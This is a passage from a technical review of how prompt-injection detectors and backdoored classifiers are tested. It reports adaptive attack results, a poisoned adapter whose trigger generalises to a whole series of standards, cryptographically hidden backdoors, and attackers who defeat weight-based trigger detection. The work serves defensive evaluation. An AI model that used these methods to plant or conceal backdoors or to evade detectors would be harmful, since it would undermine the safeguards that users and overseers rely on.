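Every rate went up, and PIGuard went from a perfect score to missing more than a quarter of the attacks. This is compatible with the 79% for the same classifier because the two studies tested different kinds of attack. Geng and colleagues searched separately for each text and counted a success if any version worked. Ma and colleagues needed one injection to work across many different user requests, which is closer to a reusable trigger.

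The success rate also depends on the language model behind the classifier, because an attack succeeds only if the classifier misses it and the model then follows it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, adaptive attacks against PIGuard succeeded 4.6% of the time, probably because that model followed fewer of the injections that got through. In the GPT-4o-mini test, PIGuard must have let through at least 28.0% of the injections, and the share could be much higher.

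### Adaptive attacks can be weak too

Ma and colleagues also ran four earlier adaptive attacks with the same number of queries. Against DataFilter, the best of them succeeded 5.7% of the time. That is less than half the 12.6% of the fixed attack, and about a sixth of the 33.4% that their own attack reached. A tester who had only the earlier attacks could have concluded that DataFilter stands up well to adaptive attackers. (The query limit was lower than the developers of those attacks recommend, which is another reason to report it.)

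Geng and colleagues found something similar on a question-answering dataset. The simpler fixed attack beat PIGuard 15% of the time. Two existing adaptive methods did no better, at 15% and 14%, but their own method reached 71%. The strongest search also depended on the defence. On news summaries, a gradient-based attack succeeded 2% of the time against PIGuard, and their method 82%. Against SecAlign++, a defence that retrains the language model itself, the gradient-based attack reached 86% and theirs 44%. A tester should therefore run several kinds of search and report the highest rate.

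More information can make a measured attack weaker. When Ma and colleagues told their attacker why each attempt had failed and gave it PIGuard's scores, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The revised injections got better at passing the classifier but worse at making the agent act. The best possible attack can't have become weaker, because an attacker can always ignore extra information, so the success rate fell because the search used the information badly.

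An adaptive result doesn't replace the fixed one, because a real attacker would use whichever attack worked better. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the fixed attack worked in about 59% of cases and the adaptive one in 52.4%. The adaptive attack did worse because Ma and colleagues required each new injection to differ from the ones it started from, a rule a real attacker wouldn't have.

Nasr and colleagues published the strongest tests so far in October 2025, using attackers with full knowledge of the defence and a lot of computing power. According to Ma and colleagues, the attack success rate against many published defences rose back above 90%, but people helped to generate many of the attacks, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

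### Who decides that an attack worked

A tester can read a classifier's decision directly, but with generated text, someone has to judge whether the answer carries out the attacker's instruction. AgentDojo can often check this with a program, for example by looking at whether a payment went through. Geng and colleagues used a language model as the judge and found it 98% accurate on 100 answers they checked by hand.

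That sounds good enough, but an adaptive attack can turn small error rates into large ones. Their search stops as soon as the judge reports a success. If a judge wrongly accepted 2% of failed attempts, independently, a search with 30 attempts would record a false success with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 0.45$$

The real problem must be much smaller. Against SecAlign++ on the question-answering data, the attack's recorded success rate was only 9%, so false successes can't have exceeded 9% of texts there. It would still be worth having people check a sample of the successes that a search finds, as well as a random sample of answers.

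### When a search finds nothing

In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) describe a defence that trains a language model to respond to a text containing an injection as it would to the same text without one. On AgentDojo, the defence cut the success rate of fixed attacks on Gemma 4 12B from 39.5% to 1.0%. They claim robustness only against fixed attacks, but they also tried PISmith, an adaptive attack that learns from its successes. For most combinations of model and defence, PISmith's reward stayed at exactly zero throughout.

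This is not good evidence of robustness, because an optimiser that learns from successes can't improve until it has one. If it makes 1,000 initial attempts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, there is about a 90% chance that all of them will fail. The attack's failure could therefore mean that the defence is excellent, or only that the optimiser had no success to learn from.

Running the same attack on the undefended model is a useful check. Fixed attacks already beat undefended Gemma 39.5% of the time, so a score of zero there would clearly indicate a problem with the optimiser. Giving the optimiser more attempts may also help. Ma and colleagues found that PISmith did substantially better against most defences with its developers' published training budget.

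Margins help here because they change even when the decision doesn't. In this invented example of a trigger search against one text, the tester records the lowest margin any trigger has produced so far.

| Tries | Flips | Lowest margin so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.2 |

The attack success rate is zero after 10,000 tries, which looks like a strong result. But every tenfold increase in tries has lowered the margin by 0.4. After $n$ tries, the lowest margin is

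$$m(n) = 1.8 - 0.4 \log_{10} n$$

This reaches zero when $n = 10^{4.5}$, or about 32,000 tries. An attacker who is willing to make 100,000 tries should expect to succeed.

The trend may not continue. If the tries were random and their margins followed a normal distribution, each tenfold increase in tries would lower the margin by slightly less than the one before. The next increase would lower it by about an eighth less than the last, or about 0.35, which is still more than enough. A curve could also flatten completely if no stronger trigger exists.

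A curve also flattens when the search gets stuck or the defence hides the gradient. Restarts, new searches from different starting points, help to distinguish these cases. If five restarts end with margins of 0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 1.1 and 0.2, the search often gets stuck and a sixth might find a flip. If they all end between 1.30 and 1.34, the result is more reassuring, but all five could be stuck for the same reason. Only a certificate, a proof that limits how far any allowed trigger can shift the margin, can rule that out. If the clean margin is 2.0 and the certificate limits the shift to 1.9, no allowed trigger can push the margin below 0.1. If a search has also reached 0.2, the true worst case is between 0.1 and 0.2.

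The tester can record margins even when simulating an attacker who sees only decisions. For a reusable trigger, the curve should follow a low percentile of the margins across many texts, with all margins measured on a fixed scale.

Language models that write answers have no single margin, but a tester can measure how far an injection moves the model's next-word predictions. Dhouib and colleagues did this for 88 pairs of texts, one with a fixed injection and one without. The average distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the original model's clean predictions was 0.338 for the original model and 0.011 for the defended one. Tracking this distance during the adaptive search would have shown whether the attack was making progress while its reward was zero.

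### What to report about the search

The threat model for an adaptive attack should specify whether the attacker could see the weights, the scores or only the decisions, and whether they knew how the defence worked. The tester should also report the number of restarts and queries, not just a time limit. If the defence votes over many copies of a text, the tester should specify whether a query means one vote or one run of the classifier, since one vote can take a thousand runs.

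It should also show the whole curve, because readers can't tell from a single point whether the success rate had stopped rising. When Ma and colleagues varied the number of revisions against PIGuard, the success rate was 26.0% after two, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Their main results report the 28.0% figure, although the rate was still rising at that point. On the travel tasks, most of the gain came after the sixth revision.

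For a classifier, a complete entry might read: "The attacker had full access to the weights and the defence, and could inject up to three tokens at any position. The attack used 20 restarts of 10,000 queries each. The highest attack success rate was 4%. The 5th percentile of margins was 0.3 and was still falling by 0.1 with each tenfold increase in queries."

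## Do the results hold for triggers and texts that were not tested?

Even after a thorough search, test results may not hold in real use, for three reasons. An attacker may use a kind of trigger that the search never produced, the deployed classifier may read texts unlike those in the test set, and someone may have planted a trigger that the tester has no reason to try. Running the same test on more inputs doesn't solve any of these problems.

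### New triggers

A tester can estimate how well a defence works against new triggers by leaving some triggers out of its training and testing it on those. *CLASP* does this for a detector of strings that overwrite the hidden state of Mamba. For each token in a document, the detector takes 409 numbers from Mamba's hidden vectors, of which 45 are single coordinates and 364 are summary statistics, such as a vector's mean and length. Decision trees use these numbers to estimate the probability that the token belongs to a trigger. The detector flags the document if any token's probability exceeds a threshold.

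The training data came from 2,483 CVs and 15 handwritten triggers. Each trigger had a twin with a similar format and length but the opposite meaning. For example, if a trigger claimed that the earlier text had been erased, its twin said that the text had been kept. The twins counted as harmless, so a detector that reacted only to the format would have raised false alarms.

The table gives F1 scores for whole documents. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of flagged documents that contain a trigger, and recall $R$ is the share of documents with a trigger that the detector flags.

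| Triggers left out of training | 409 features | Best 200 features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| One at a time, average | 0.988 | 0.969 |
| Five direct commands | 0.949 | 0.943 |
| Five fake system or error messages | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Five control tokens and claims of deletion | 0.799 | 0.822 |

Leaving out one trigger barely lowers the score, but the test is lenient because the test documents also contained the 14 known triggers, which hide failures on the new one. With 200 features, the detector missed 3.8% of the documents with triggers. If a third of those documents contained the new trigger and accounted for every miss, the detector missed 11% of that third. The threshold was also retuned on each test set, which is impossible for an unseen trigger. In seven of the 15 runs, the score for individual tokens was higher with a trigger left out than with all 15 known, so the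 averages are weak evidence of how well the detector handles a new trigger.

Leaving out a whole family of triggers is a better test. When trained without control tokens or claims of deletion, the 409-feature detector missed 18% of the documents with triggers, and 22% of the documents it flagged were harmless. This family also had the three lowest document scores in the easier test, with either number of features. Those scores belonged to its two control tokens and to a claim that the earlier context had been blacked out.

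Dropping 209 features lowered token-level F1 by one point when every trigger was known and by six points when one was new. The loss also varied widely by trigger, with 17.9 points for a command in capitals and 1.5 for another command. Features that look redundant on known triggers may therefore be needed to detect a new one. The smaller set did slightly better on the hardest trigger family, though, so more features don't always improve detection.

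The best threshold for individual tokens also fell, from 0.34 with known triggers to between 0.04 and 0.21 when the trigger family was new. A threshold set on known triggers would therefore miss more of the new ones. The triggers were all fixed, handwritten strings, and the paper includes no adaptive attacks.

### Variants of a planted trigger

When an attacker plants a trigger, a tester also needs to know which other strings have the same effect. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tests this on a prompt-injection classifier built from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The attacker added 50 examples to a training set of 546. Each added example was an attack labelled as harmless, with a citation of the same numbered internet standard in front. The experiment then put 42 different prefixes in front of attacks from the test set.

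| Prefix | Attacks classified as harmless |
|---|---|
| The trained trigger | 100% |
| The trigger with changed capitals, spacing or punctuation | 100% |
| Other standards in the same series, with a section number | 96% |
| Standards in the same series, no section number | 90% |
| Standards from other bodies, with a section number | 17% |
| Standards from other bodies, no section number | 18% |
| A section number alone | 5% |
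| Random rare phrases | 3% |

The classifier had learned to react to the abbreviation that names the series, and the rest of the citation had little effect. A filter that blocks only the exact trigger would leave the attacker with thousands of substitutes. A tester who tried citations in general, but none from this series, would see only a weak effect.

With 20 poisoned examples, the backdoor was weaker and narrower. The trained trigger worked in 53% of attacks, and other standards in the series worked in 26%.

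Which variants work also depends on the model. In a small Llama model, the same kind of poisoning tied the backdoor to the trigger's first word, a common word. Prefixes that began with that word succeeded 90% of the time, and other prefixes 5%. A different trigger, made of ordinary English words, still worked after some changes in wording but not after changes in capitalization, and no other category of prefix set it off. A tester can't tell from the trigger alone which part of it the model has learned.

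Here too, the right baseline is a harmless insertion. The clean classifier, which has no backdoor, missed 5 of the 60 attacks without a prefix but only 1 with the trigger in front. Adding a prefix seems to make attacks easier for this classifier to catch, so a comparison with untouched text would understate the backdoor's effect.

### New kinds of text

A trigger can lower margins by the same amount on two kinds of text and still flip far more decisions on one of them. Suppose a trigger lowers every margin by 0.5. If 3% of the classifier's correct decisions on the test set have margins below 0.5, the attack success rate is 3%. If the classifier is deployed on emails, and 15% of its correct decisions on them have margins below 0.5, the rate is 15%.

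Two studies of detectors for prompt injection and similar attacks show how much a classifier's performance can vary between kinds of text. Both measure the decisions that a trigger would have to flip, although neither inserts trigger tokens. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained a simple linear classifier on the hidden vectors of Llama 3.1 8B. In ordinary cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts at random, the AUROC was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin instead tested on one whole dataset at a time after training on the others.

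| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, same source in training | Accuracy, source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Half attacks, half harmless | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Safeguard | 30% attacks | 97.9% | 96.7% |

False positives on the emails rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, and missed password attacks from 0.5% to 20.6%. (The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so a gap of one point, as for Safeguard, may mean nothing.)

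A likely reason is that many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text. A classifier can label prompts from these datasets correctly just by identifying their source, and a second classifier identified the right dataset 89% of the time from the same hidden vectors. Fomin doesn't claim that this explains the whole gap. Removing the 14 most suspicious features from a related classifier had almost no effect, and seven standard remedies changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

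Part of the drop in AUROC may come from pooling the scores of separately trained classifiers, one for each dataset left out. If one classifier gives generally higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even if each ranks its own texts perfectly. The accuracies in the table don't have this problem, but they depend on the threshold, which was 0.5 throughout. The best threshold for a new dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

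Leaving out one dataset can also be too easy a test if a similar dataset stays in training. Two of the datasets consist of plain requests for harmful content. The classifier caught 71% of these requests when Fomin left out one of the two datasets at a time, and 45% when he left out both. As with the trigger families, results get worse as a tester removes more of the training data that resembles the test material.

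### What a threshold fixed in advance shows

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three prompt-injection detectors, five times each, and kept all paraphrases of a prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data. They chose the detectors' thresholds before looking at any unusual texts. The best detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, had an F1 of 0.988 on the ordinary test set and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts in that set.

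They then tried 872 harmless prompts from public collections, selected for mentioning topics such as security, system prompts or instructions. The same detector flagged 31.4% of them at the standard threshold of 0.5, and 32.8% with thresholds tuned on ordinary validation data. These prompts are deliberately hard, so neither figure estimates the false positive rate in normal use.

Fixing the threshold in advance matters because choosing it after seeing the results would have lowered the reported false positive rate. Shire and Kim also tried every threshold that kept F1 on the ordinary test set at 0.95 or more, and the lowest false positive rate they could reach on the hard prompts was 22.6%. That is ten points lower than the rate at the threshold fixed in advance, but a developer couldn't have known beforehand which threshold would achieve it.

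Even the hindsight threshold blocks more than a fifth of these prompts, so the threshold isn't the main problem. In one training run, 63% of the hard harmless prompts (including some that Shire and Kim wrote themselves) scored 0.1 or less and 32% scored 0.9 or more. Few scored in between, so moving the threshold within that range changes few decisions. This also explains why the detectors performed about equally well across five runs that differed only in their random seeds, even though the tuned thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

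A DistilBERT detector caught at least 99% of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial terms, but only 43.5% of those phrased in programming terms. An average over the four subjects would hide this weakness from a developer whose users mostly write code.

Harmless insertions also caused false positives. Shire and Kim took 333 hard harmless prompts and wrapped them in a data format, padded them with other text or added an official-looking prefix. The DeBERTa detector flagged 81% of the altered prompts, compared with 38% of the full set of hard prompts without additions. A benign insertion control that uses only easy texts would miss these errors.

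They also tried to fix the false positives by adding 419 handwritten harmless prompts about security to the training data. The DeBERTa detector's false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on similar handwritten prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the prompts from public collections. Testing only on handwritten prompts would therefore have made the fix look successful.

### Planted triggers that nobody thinks to test

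As in the earlier poisoning tests, clean accuracy does little to reveal a backdoor. In the adapter experiment, the classifier with a fully working backdoor correctly labelled only one fewer of the 116 clean test texts than the untampered classifier did. The tester therefore has to try possible triggers.

If the trigger is a single token, a tester can try every token in the vocabulary. With BERT's vocabulary and 300 texts, this means running the classifier about nine million times, which takes a lot of compute but is possible. If the trigger is three tokens long, a million random attempts have a 1 in 28 million chance of including it. The odds are better if many variants of the trigger also activate the backdoor, but the tester doesn't know how many do.

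Cryptography offers a way to make the search hopeless. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 how to build a backdoor from a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check:

1. The attacker adds a check to the classifier. It tests whether one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest.
2. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it gives the original one.
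3. A tester who found an input on which the tampered and original classifiers differ would have forged a signature. If forging is infeasible, so is finding such an input.

This proof assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and has limited computing power. Someone who could read the program might notice the check. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for two simple kinds of two-layer network with random features. For these networks, even a tester who sees all the weights can't efficiently detect the backdoor, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

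Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reviews later work. Choudhary and colleagues extended the result for visible weights to pretrained image models, including vision transformers. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that, in one class of deep networks, a backdoor can stay hidden even from a tester with unlimited computing power.

All these results assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. An attacker who only poisons training data has to get the model to learn the check. Kaneko argues that this limits what such an attacker can hide, because a check that a model can learn from examples can also be reconstructed from its weights.

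The signature proof also needs long triggers. A common type of signature has 512 bits, and a token from BERT's vocabulary encodes about 15, so a signature takes about 35 tokens, which differ for every text. A reusable three-token trigger encodes only about 45 bits, and it is hard to find because the search takes a lot of computation. But a certificate from random deletion can rule out the trigger's effect on a given text without finding it.

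### Searching for the trigger

Since ordinary tests can't show that a backdoor is absent, a tester can look for signs that one is present. The simplest method is to try a varied set of prefixes and see whether any works unusually well. If prefix $p$ gets a share $r_p$ of attacks past the classifier, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* uses the gap

$$g = \max_p r_p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p$$

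where $m$ is the number of prefixes. If one of 15 prefixes succeeds 40% of the time and the others 2%, the average is 4.5% and the gap is 35.5 points.

The test covered 30 poisoned adapters and four clean ones. The gap separated all 30 from the clean ones when the 20 prefixes included other standards from the trigger's series, but not the trigger itself. When the prefixes included no standards from that series, the gap identified 25. The five it missed all had weak backdoors, planted with 15 to 19 examples. No other kind of prefix set off the backdoor whose trigger was made of ordinary words, and the gap failed entirely to detect it.

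The false positive rate is also very uncertain. The threshold was set just high enough to avoid flagging the four clean adapters, so it could not have produced false alarms on them. Even if the threshold had been fixed beforehand, four correct results would show only that the false positive rate is at most 53%, with 95% confidence.

A tester who has the weights can check for poisoning without guessing prefixes. The same paper computes how much the size of an adapter's changes varies between parts of the model. This measure separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly (AUROC 1.000) on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the AUROC was 0.65 because differences between random seeds outweighed the effect of the poisoning.

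Khilar tries to recover the trigger itself from the weights, without running the suspect model. The method works as follows:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's to get the changes that fine-tuning made.
2. For each token $t$ in the vocabulary, measure how strongly the changes in the early layers act on it. Call this $a(t)$.
3. Repeat the measurement on about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model, and calculate their average $\mu(t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(t)$.
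4. Rank the tokens by
$$z(t) = \frac{a(t) - \mu(t)}{\sigma(t)}$$
and report the highest, ignoring punctuation and short fragments.

Step 3 is essential because fine-tuning strengthens many of the same tokens whatever the task. Token rankings by $a(t)$ had a correlation of 0.78 between two unrelated clean models. Suppose one token scores 9.0 in the suspect model and averages 8.5 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 1.0. A second token scores 4.0 in the suspect model and averages 2.0 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The first token has the higher raw score, but its $z$ is 0.5, compared with 5 for the second.

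Khilar tested the method on small language models trained to answer questions about capital cities. The planted trigger made the models agree with a wrong answer that the user suggested. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the token that the method ranked highest was part of the trigger. When the attacker left the early layers unchanged during training, the method still succeeded in 12 of 14 cases, and in 10 of 12 when the attacker also tried to disguise this.

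Two other attackers defeated the method. One kept the backdoor out of all the layers that the method examines and filled those layers with misleading changes, and recovery fell to 0 of 16. The other trained the model to keep the statistic low, and the method failed on all eight models while the backdoor still worked every time. Neither the models nor the task closely resembles a large text classifier, so even the method's successes may not carry over to one.

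The method always ranks some token highest, even in a clean model, so the top token is only a candidate. The tester has to insert it and its likely completions into texts and compare their effects with those of harmless tokens. Finding the trigger doesn't repair the model. When Khilar restored all the weights the method reads to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

| Method | What the tester needs | Where it failed |
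|---|---|---|
| Trying prefixes | Permission to run the model, labelled attacks, clean adapters to set the threshold | Weak backdoors and triggers unlike any prefix tried |
| Variation in adapter weights | The weights, and comparable adapters to set the threshold | A larger version of the model |
| Ranking tokens by weight changes | The weights, the base model, about five clean fine-tuned versions | Attackers who plan for the method |

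A company that rents a classifier through an online service can use only the first method. Other searches that run the model have had mixed results. According to Khilar's review, the best search detected 36 of 41 models with planted behaviour, with no false alarms, but in an earlier competition, gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of triggers, roughly as many as random guessing.

What a failed search means depends on who the attacker might be. Suppose that 10% of models from some source have a backdoor, and a search finds 90% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the model has one is

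$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 1.1\%$$

If the attackers all know the method and can evade it, the search finds none of their backdoors, and the chance is still 10%.
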